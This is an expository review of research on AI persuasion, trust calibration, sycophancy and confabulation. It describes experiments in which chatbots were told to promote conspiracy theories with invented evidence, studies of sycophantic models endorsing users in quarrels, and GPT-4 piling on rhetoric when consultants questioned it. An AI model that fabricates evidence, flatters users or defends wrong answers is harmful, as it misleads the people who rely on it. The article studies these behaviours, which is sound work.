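If people can't spot false claims, a model might promote a false belief as easily as it can correct one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory and, in all but the third experiment, allowed it to invent evidence.

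The experiment had no control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found essentially no change after an unrelated chat. The table gives the average change in belief.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
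| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards. One participant began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the claim with fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

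Arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage on average, but it did seem to make very large changes of mind more likely. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

People who had been misled also trusted AI more afterward. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. The difference is small, and in the second experiment it fell just short of statistical significance. One sentence in the paper's pooled analysis reports the opposite result, but it contradicts the abstract, the discussion and the individual experiments.

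Participants answered before they knew that the model might have deceived them. They also rated the misleading model as more informative and less adversarial. Each had chosen a theory they half believed, so a model arguing for it partly agreed with them, and they may have rated it more highly for that reason.

The researchers then told these participants about the deception and had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% finished at 10%. This is encouraging, but few people misled outside a laboratory can expect a correction like this one, which came immediately from a model that had the whole transcript and included an admission that the first model might have lied.

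Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped. This reduced its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its effect when arguing against them almost unchanged. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations, the model made no real attempt to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts.

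When the model did make the case, it kept 64% of its usual persuasive effect by selecting and arranging true statements, as someone might keep a person off a plane by mentioning recent crashes. This third experiment used a separate group of participants, about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. But age did not predict how much people changed their views, so the difference is probably real.

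Without any instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and average belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Of the other three recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive and had the smallest share of false claims. False claims made up 41% of its case for the theories, compared with 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

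What people were willing to say in public did not closely match what they believed. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The share willing to post in support of the conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after a model argued for it, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more cautious about sharing a conspiracy theory than about privately coming to believe it.

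### Why people argue back less

People seem to object less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to another person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's opinion.

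Participants who thought they were facing an AI disagreed less, used "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people come up with reasons for their position, and these reasons strengthen it.

People argued less with AI because they saw little point. In pilot studies they rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was programmed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. When researchers tested this explanation by telling participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants aimed to persuade their partner. Tomaino reports that the AI label no longer gave an advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

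These interventions support the explanation much more strongly than earlier correlations did. In a debate experiment described by the magazine Reason, people agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI, but they may have guessed "AI" because the opponent was convincing.

A model's ability to argue back probably doesn't fully explain why it persuades people. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which people were more open to opposing political messages when the messages were attributed to AI. However, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations work whether or not people recognize their partner as AI.

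Many AI models change their positions under a little pressure. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) reports that they shift further as a conversation goes on, on matters of opinion as well as misinformation. But MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 consultants in which GPT-4 defended its answers when the consultants questioned them.

A user who accepts a wrong answer without objecting may therefore miss an easy chance to correct it. But telling everyone to argue more would not solve the problem, because users who are wrong would come up with more reasons for their mistakes, and an easily persuaded model would agree with them.

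### Susceptibility as a trait and as a state

Susceptibility is how far a person or model moves in response to a particular attempt at influence. In people it can be a trait, a lasting tendency to move more than others across topics and occasions. It can also be a state, such as being tired, being unsure about a subject or thinking that there is no point in arguing. Tomaino's experiments altered a state, since a simple instruction changed how far people moved. If the manager shifts by 20 points in one conversation, nobody can tell whether she is generally easy to persuade or was only easier to persuade that day without measuring her repeatedly.

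Costello and colleagues had only one persuasive conversation per person, but they still looked for characteristics associated with larger belief changes. They estimated each person's swing, the difference between the belief change expected after a case for the theory and after a case against it. The average swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable.

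Trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of how far people moved. An increase of one standard deviation in trust went with 5.4 more points of swing. Frequent AI users were harder to move, and more educated people were slightly harder to move. Political views, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with susceptibility. The swing also varied greatly by subject. It was 38.7 points for theories that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for theories of a cover-up at Area 51, the American military base. Someone who looks gullible on one topic might therefore be hard to move on another.

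*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, an Italian project in which 770 adults talked to a model once a week for four weeks, for a total of 3,080 conversations. Each person discussed a single topic throughout, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and a small model from Mistral. After each session, participants rated how strongly they held their original position and how much the conversation had changed their views.

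People's convictions were fairly stable, and those who began very sure of their position rarely became much less sure. Reports of having changed one's mind varied more. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of these reports, but people who were agreeable, extraverted or enjoyed demanding thinking also reported more change. The link with enjoying demanding thinking fits the finding that models persuade by supplying information, since people who enjoy thinking may take in more of it.

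A machine-learning model using these and other characteristics explained 34% of the variation in reported change. A more conventional regression explained 17%, or 55% when it included a separate baseline for each person. The additional 38 percentage points reflect stable differences between people that the measured characteristics did not capture. Some people may be easier to persuade, or the differences may come from how people answer surveys, since someone who always puts the slider near 70 will look consistently persuadable.

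The paper's title claims too much. Talk2AI had no control group without AI conversations, so it can't show how much the models changed anyone's mind, let alone that they persuade only certain people. Carrillo and colleagues say that reported change is better understood as a feeling of having been influenced. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited finished all four sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusual. In the first three rounds, the chat interface also offered ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" If Tomaino is right, encouraging people to argue may have made them harder to persuade.

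Both studies link trust in AI to greater movement, but neither changed people's trust to see what would happen. Trust may make people easier to persuade, or agreeable people may both trust readily and like to say that they have learned something. In Talk2AI, participants answered the trust questions before every session, so from the second week onwards their trust could have resulted from earlier conversations.

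Predicting who will be persuaded is enough to decide whom to study or protect, but showing that lowering someone's trust would protect them would require an experiment that randomly varies people's trust.

### Whether one success makes the next easier

A person whom a model has persuaded once might be easier to persuade again, because the first conversation raises trust and trusting people move further. Figures from Costello and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this effect. In their first experiment, trust rose by about a third of a standard deviation among people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory. If each standard deviation of trust really caused 5.4 more points of swing, that rise would add about 1.8 points to an average swing of about 26. One conversation would make little difference through increased trust, but many could add up to more unless trust soon levelled off.

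Experience might also make people more resistant, which would fit the finding that frequent users were harder to persuade. Repeated conversations did not visibly weaken people's convictions in Talk2AI, and an eight-week field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot found only a very small shift. But both studies kept each person on a single topic, so they don't show whether persuading someone on one topic makes them easier to persuade on another.

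No study appears to have tested this directly. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, many people took part in several sessions on different issues. The researchers adjusted for the number of earlier conversations to compare persuaders fairly. They leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Finding that the same people moved each time would not answer the question, because those people might have been easy to persuade from the start.

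A better test would randomly assign people to a first conversation with either a fast, highly persuasive model or a slowed-down one. A few weeks later, everyone would discuss a new topic with the same model. If the people who started with the fast model changed their views more, that would be evidence that persuasion carries over from one topic to the next. Giving some people a human partner in the second round would show whether they had become easier to persuade in general or only easier for AI to persuade.

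## Trust, and whether it follows accuracy

Among people who discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4o, those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. This is a problem if people keep trusting a model that is usually wrong, but not if the model is usually right.

Trust is a person's expectation that a source is accurate and well-meaning. Reliance is acting on the source's advice, whatever the person says about trusting it. For example, the manager may tell her colleagues that she doesn't trust chatbots, yet rely on one when she copies its summary of the rules on working time into her proposal an hour before the board meeting.

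Calibration is the match between how much someone relies on a chatbot and how accurate it is. If she relies heavily on its summaries of employment law and they are nearly always right, her reliance is sensible, even if she tells her colleagues she doesn't trust it. If she relies just as heavily on its guesses about what her competitors pay, and half of those are wrong, her calibration is poor. A questionnaire about trust wouldn't measure this, so researchers have to know how accurate the source is and watch what people do with its advice.

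### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled the accuracy of the adviser they gave people. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a canoe into the water (the level falls). The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

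Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer in all of them, in two or in none. Whatever its record, it agreed with the student in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. After each conversation the student answered again and then saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the student adopted its answer.

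The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to see them or not, and dropped the adviser that was right half the time. In the first two experiments, the fifth and last conversation was about a question the student was unsure of, with an average confidence of just over 20%. The third experiment was a harder test because its last conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly and was about 95% sure of, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

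| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied more on the adviser that had been right, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, people relied somewhat more on the consistently wrong adviser than on the consistently right one, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

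Feedback did not make people well calibrated. Students in the first experiment rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just adopted its answer. Some of that was indecision, since the researchers estimated that people this unsure would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance.

In the third experiment, 67% of the people who had seen the adviser get four out of four answers right then let it talk them out of a correct answer. Among people who had the same adviser but no feedback, 38% did. People are more likely to be misled by a source's next mistake when they have seen its good record. This setup is probably closer to ordinary use than an adviser that is always wrong, since most people use chatbots that are right most of the time.

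People also learned more about the adviser's accuracy than about its intentions. Students who had seen it fail four times thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. The researchers had in fact told it to argue for wrong answers and allowed it to lie.

Half of the students in the third experiment received only a one-line message naming an answer, instead of a conversation. These hints were much less persuasive than conversations (17% against 42% overall). When given feedback, though, students still followed more hints from a reliable source (25%) than from an unreliable one (6%). They may therefore have been learning whether a clue was good or bad, as they would with a weather forecast, without forming anything like a relationship with the adviser.

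All of this happened within a single session, and nobody earned money for being right. People with more at stake might have been more careful.

### Reliance that starts high

On a simple account, people come to trust a chatbot more after trying it and finding it useful. Jones and colleagues tested this most directly in their fourth experiment, in which 263 American adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone saw the correct answers, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

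| Adviser | First conversation | Fifth, after four right | Fifth, after two right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 50% | 51% | 45% |

Reliance on GPT-5 was high before it had any track record, and the rise from 83% to 90% was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. GPT-5 argued for the correct answer in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones, which makes the rise in reliance look too small. When the researchers compared conversations in which it was right equally often, reliance began at 74%. Four right answers raised it by 16 points, and a mixed record lowered it by 19. The gain was barely statistically significant, and the researchers hadn't planned that comparison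 in advance, but the result hardly suggests that trust can't grow.

The participants had also probably all talked to a chatbot before the experiment. In the exit survey, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI system, so they may have already formed some trust in such systems. The experiments do provide evidence against the idea that use alone builds trust. In the second experiment, without feedback, reliance stayed the same over the five conversations. People seem to need evidence about the answers before they change how much they rely on the source. That might help to explain why frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, as they have had more chances to notice a model's mistakes.

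The human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record. They were not experts, and the researchers had assigned them a side at random. Even when that side was correct, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People who heard explanations like that may have attributed the right answers to luck. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The gap might well be smaller if the human advisers knew some physics.

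### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues found that advisers had only a limited advantage when arguing for true claims, so people still need feedback. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded in 65% of final conversations when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded in 78% and 63%, respectively, a difference just short of statistical significance.

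Across all four experiments, the models' advantage from arguing for the truth was larger when listeners were more confident in their own answers. It was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 for those who were 90% confident. The advantage didn't appear with one-line hints, so people apparently had to both know something already and hear the argument. They were rarely in that position, since they gave only about a fifth of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, partly because the researchers had picked questions that trip people up.

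Some people noticed the falsehoods but did not learn to distrust the adviser. In the early conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the adviser adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also estimated afterwards that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors. Yet by the fifth conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

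People who rated themselves as more expert scored better on the questions but were not measurably harder to persuade. People who enjoy demanding thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Carrillo and colleagues found the reverse, but they relied on people's own reports of having changed their minds.

### Questions without an answer key

Some everyday uses of a chatbot provide quick feedback, such as whether code runs or a cake rises. But advice about diet, savings or a career may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then the person has forgotten where it came from. Other outcomes have too many possible causes to show whether the advice was good. If the manager's company adopts a four-day week and sales fall, the cause may be the new hours, the economy or a competitor. Many historical, political and personal disputes are never settled. People also tend to ask about things they don't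 know, so they are poorly equipped to spot errors.

A user can get some feedback on a chatbot's accuracy by asking it questions she can already answer. This is worth doing, but a chatbot that is accurate about her industry may still be poor on tax law.

People who can't check whether an adviser is right can also judge it by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This is reasonable for people who are usually right, because advisers who agree with them will usually be right too, but it leads people who are usually wrong to trust the worst advisers. Jones and colleagues prevented this in their study by making the adviser agree with students in exactly half of the early conversations, on questions the students had got wrong half the time. Outside the laboratory,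 nothing prevents people from judging advisers this way, and sycophantic models readily agree with them.

### Trusting an adviser that agrees

Who is right in a quarrel is a good example of a question with no established correct answer. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 1,605 Americans imagined they had written a Reddit post about behaviour that the community had condemned. Each read a reply that either defended or criticised the behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to a preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the model was told to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

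People who heard the defence rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, depending on the experiment. They were also 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were smallest in the live chats about real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those who had heard the defence apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had heard criticism.

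People also trusted the approving adviser more. They rated its competence and integrity about half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 7, and in the live chats they rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the imagined quarrels, the approving adviser contradicted the community's verdict, so people placed more trust in the adviser that agreed with them, even though it was less accurate as far as anyone could judge. Trust also rose among the people whom GPT-4o had misled about conspiracy theories they half believed.

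In one of the reading experiments, participants read the same reply, but some thought a person had written it and others thought an AI system had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and thought its advice was worse, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Labeling text as AI-written may reduce how much people say they trust it without reducing its effect on them.

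These experiments had no neutral adviser, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They instead compared a model that always approves with one that always disapproves. The gap in trust could arise because people trust an AI more when it agrees with them or less when it disagrees, and the design can't separate the two. It is also less clear that the live chats made anyone's judgement worse, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have had little to apologise for.

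An adviser can disagree with people and still influence them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser contradicted every student in the last conversation, and 79% of them adopted its answer. But these students were unsure of their answers about a canoe and probably had little pride invested in them, whereas in a quarrel a person's self-esteem is at stake. A model can also contradict a claim while complimenting the person who made it. In Jones and colleagues' analysis of the conversations, flattery was the tactic most strongly linked to success, even when it came in the adviser's opening message. That is only a correlation, and Frantzi and colleagues found no such link in spoken conversations about feminism.

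Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, see a feedback loop in which this behaviour distorts people's judgement and also keeps them coming back. That is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues measured people's intention to return after one encounter and did not track whether they returned.

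### Conversational style and tools for checking

The way a model talks can affect trust separately from what it recommends. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one ready-made question and received a false answer in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

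People found the conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people ordinarily assume machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or sense emotion, and that a chatty style keeps this assumption from coming to mind.

Other evidence on style is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that giving replies the tone of a close friend made no difference to how people judged the quarrel and little difference to their trust. Yazan (2026) found that a warm style increased reliance indirectly, by making people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong. Tone may matter more for medical facts that people can't assess than for quarrels in which they have already taken a side, though no experiment has compared the two.

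Liao and Sundar also tested ways of getting people to check an AI's answers. One group saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups had a button that looked for evidence behind the answer, which one group had to click before continuing and the other could ignore. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. The warning alone did not reduce trust, but clicking the button did. Nearly half of the people who could ignore the button clicked it, but they may have been suspicious to begin with, so the results from the required button are stronger evidence that checking itself reduced trust.

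However, the assistant in this study gave only false answers, so a button that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones. To test whether such tools improve calibration, researchers would have to mix true and false answers and measure whether trust falls only for the false ones.

Another weakness of optional checks is that the people who most need them are the least likely to use them. Participants in Yazan's study could search the web and consult other chatbots, but they still relied too much on the one in front of them. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and very little on the answer itself. Those who consulted a second AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who used an ordinary web search did not, but this may be because more careful people chose to consult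 a second system. Questioning the same chatbot again is a poor substitute, since GPT-4 defended its answers when consultants challenged them.

Regular help with checking might also weaken people's ability to check for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and their pictures were real, and discussed their judgements with an AI system. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had its help. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small and needs repeating. If the decline is real, a button that only gives a verdict could cause a similar one, so anyone testing such a button should also test how well its users judge news after they lose it.

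## Confabulation by models and by people

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer will often ask for the reasons behind it. That helps only if the reasons are real.

Confabulation is presenting a false account or justification as true, without intending to deceive. Neurologists use the word when patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with events that never happened. The table distinguishes confabulation from related concepts, using invented examples about the four-day week.

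| Term | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | An invented account fills a gap, with no intent to deceive | A chatbot supports its answer with a trial at a Danish insurer that never took place |
| Lying | The speaker thinks the claim is false and wants the listener to believe it | A consultant invents the same trial to sell the manager a training course |
| Honest error | The claim has a real source, but the speaker misread or misremembered it | A colleague reports a gain of 12% from a real trial that found 2% |
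| Hallucination, in the broad sense | A model states any plausible falsehood with confidence | A chatbot gives the wrong year for a real trial |
| Sycophancy | The answer follows what the user wants to hear | A chatbot calls the manager's one anecdote strong evidence |

These categories overlap. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" for overconfident, plausible falsehoods, which include both a model's confabulations and simple mistakes about dates. If the chatbot invents the Danish trial because the manager clearly hopes for one, that is both confabulation and sycophancy.

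Researchers also disagree about what to call a model's false statements. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes the main positions. Some object to "hallucination" because models don't perceive anything. Others prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. "Confabulation" doesn't imply perception, but it does suggest belief, since a patient who confabulates believes the story, and a model may not believe anything.

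### How one false claim leads to another

Suppose someone asks a model whether 9,677 is prime, and it begins its answer with "No". The number is prime, but in ordinary writing an answer that starts this way usually goes on to name two factors. Once the model has written "No", the most probable continuation is therefore a false factorization.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Missing knowledge therefore can't account for most of these false explanations.

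More recent rates come from Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, who checked the claims in long answers by open models. The main measure is a relative risk,

P(next claim is false | this claim is false) / P(next claim is false | this claim is true).

In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, this ratio rose from 1.08 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 for one with 8 billion. The larger model followed a true claim with a false one about 29% of the time, so the ratio implies a rate of roughly 50% after a false claim. Some of this may be because difficult subjects produce several errors in a row. Chakrabarti partly controlled for that by looking at answers that contained both true and false claims, and the pattern remained.

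Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one to study what happens after the first false claim. For a possible next fragment *x*, their disagreement is ln *p*(*x*) − ln *q*(*x*), where *p* is the model's probability and *q* the stronger model's. At the first false claim, the model's uncertainty jumped, as did the average and spread of this disagreement. The uncertainty halved within a single fragment, but the disagreement took three to five fragments to halve, so the model was briefly writing confidently on a false premise.

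Invented support is harder to detect when it follows another false claim. One common detection method has the model answer several times and measures how much the meanings differ. Its scores were about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series.

Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing, reducing the spread of the disagreement without changing its average. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The result is good evidence that the errors depend on what the model has just written, but the correction used the stronger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

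Chakrabarti reports growth in the error rate relative to its starting value, which makes any growth look large when the starting rate is low. The paper's headline claim that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading. The table converts some of the published figures back into error rates on LongFact++, a test that calls for long factual answers.

| Qwen3 model | False claims at the start of an answer | False claims at the end |
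|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 63% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% |

The largest model is the most accurate throughout, but the later claims in its answers are still much less accurate than the opening ones. A reader who checks only the opening claims will overestimate the accuracy of the rest. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are far stronger than these, so their error rates are probably lower.

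### GPT-4 and the consultants

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4's analysis. The consultants used the model to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that GPT-4 responded to their questions with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies and flattery but the same recommendation. Further questions brought a wider mix of logical argument, rapport and claims to credibility.

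Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants, while Walsh mentions 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Most likely, 244 took part and the finding rests on the 72 (30%) who challenged the model. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a blog post by Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in AI auditing, counts 132 attempts at validation. If that is right, each person made fewer than two on average, and the evidence for the later stages of the escalation comes from a minority of this small group.

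The researchers logged the conversations and sorted GPT-4's persuasive moves into 14 tactics under the classical headings of credibility, logic and emotion. Apologising counts as an appeal to credibility, comparing data as an appeal to logic and affirming the user's point as an appeal to emotion. These categories are so broad that almost any helpful reply to "Can you justify this?" would contain a persuasive tactic, even if the recommendation were correct. The coding describes GPT-4's style well, but it is weaker evidence that the model was resisting correction.

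Downes (2026) raises similar doubts, arguing that the model dates from 2023, that the task may have no correct answer, and that a model told to validate its answer will naturally defend it. The task probably does have a correct answer. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an overlapping team scored answers to what appears to be the same task as right or wrong, and consultants with GPT-4 were correct 19 percentage points less often than those without it. The last objection is harder to answer. The consultants also decided when to push back and how hard, so the study can't show how much their challenges caused the escalation. GPT-4's replies might have become longer and more elaborate anyway as the conversation went on.

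A user who asks for a check and receives a lot of new material is worse off, because each new figure also needs checking and some may be confabulated. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes consultants receiving large volumes of data and analysis they had not requested.

### Why models yield in some studies and dig in in others

GPT-4's persistence seems to conflict with the experiments in which models gave way. *Study*, a September 2026 press release from the University of Arizona, describes another such experiment, involving long conversations with seven older models. All seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics, and some went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement.

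| Study | Task | Challenge | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randazzo and colleagues | Business recommendation with a long analysis | Questions, fact-checks and disagreement | GPT-4 | Persuasive tactics in replies | Defended its recommendation |
| Jiang and colleagues | Everyday controversies, with an assigned side | Arguments for the other side | GPT-4o | The model's rating of its stance | Moved towards the person |
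| Huang and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | Up to four messages for a false answer | Six, including GPT-4o-mini | Answer when asked again | Often abandoned correct answers |
| University of Arizona | Factual statements | Repeated falsehoods and argumentative prompts | Seven, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 | Acceptance or rejection of falsehoods | Varied, with some wavering |

Some of the conflict between studies comes from how they score models' replies. A model may open with "You are correct in your assessment" and then repeat its old recommendation. Randazzo and colleagues would record this as an emotional appeal, whereas a study that counted expressions of agreement might record it as a concession. In the Arizona research, DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable model mainly because it tended to answer sarcastically, which made its replies hard to interpret.

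The model's age could matter but is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4, was the most likely of the seven models to reaffirm misinformation.

The kind of challenge probably matters more. Many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, which invites a defence without suggesting another answer. Huang and colleagues' persuaders argued for a particular false answer, the kind of challenge that *Not One Belief* found most effective. Small changes of wording can also reverse the result. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini kept its correct answers 83% of the time against Huang and colleagues' basic persuasive messages, but only 41% when the messages also used statistics. For Mistral 7B, adding statistics raised the figure from 45% to 60%. An appeal to the listener's self-esteem lowered the figure to 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Mistral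 7B.

The tasks also differ in how much of the model's own writing is in the context. GPT-4 had already written an analysis favouring one brand before it was questioned, while the models in Huang and colleagues' tests had given only a short answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traced yielding in multiple-choice tests to a few attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text. Some heads respond to persuasive keywords and change which option is marked for selection, and others then copy that option into the answer. A long recommendation has no list of options to switch between, and it is not yet clear whether the same mechanism operates there.

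These findings can plausibly be reconciled if models tend to continue whatever the context supports most heavily. That may be the user's claim after several messages that name the same wrong answer, or the model's own conclusion after pages of analysis and a request to justify them. In both cases, the quality of the evidence has too little influence on the response. This would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 could identify most of its false claims when they appeared on their own. No study has varied these factors together, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

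To settle this, researchers could give one model the same business case many times, starting from a correct recommendation in half the conversations and a wrong one in the rest. They would randomly assign each conversation one of four challenges: a request for justification, a bare "Are you sure?", a named alternative without reasons, or a named alternative with decisive evidence. In some conversations they would delete the model's analysis and leave only its recommendation, or present the analysis as another consultant's work. They would then ask the model for a final recommendation in a fixed format. Raters who didn't know which condition each conversation belonged to would code the rhetoric.

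If the model sticks to its answer because of its own earlier text, deleting the analysis should make it more likely to change the answer. If it sticks to its answer because it was asked to justify it, it should defend the answer with or without the analysis, but change it when the user names an alternative. A model with good judgement would respond mainly to the decisive evidence. Until someone runs such a test, Walsh's advice to check facts outside the chat is sensible.

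### People who defend choices they never made

People also invent reasons for choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

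Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When participants missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

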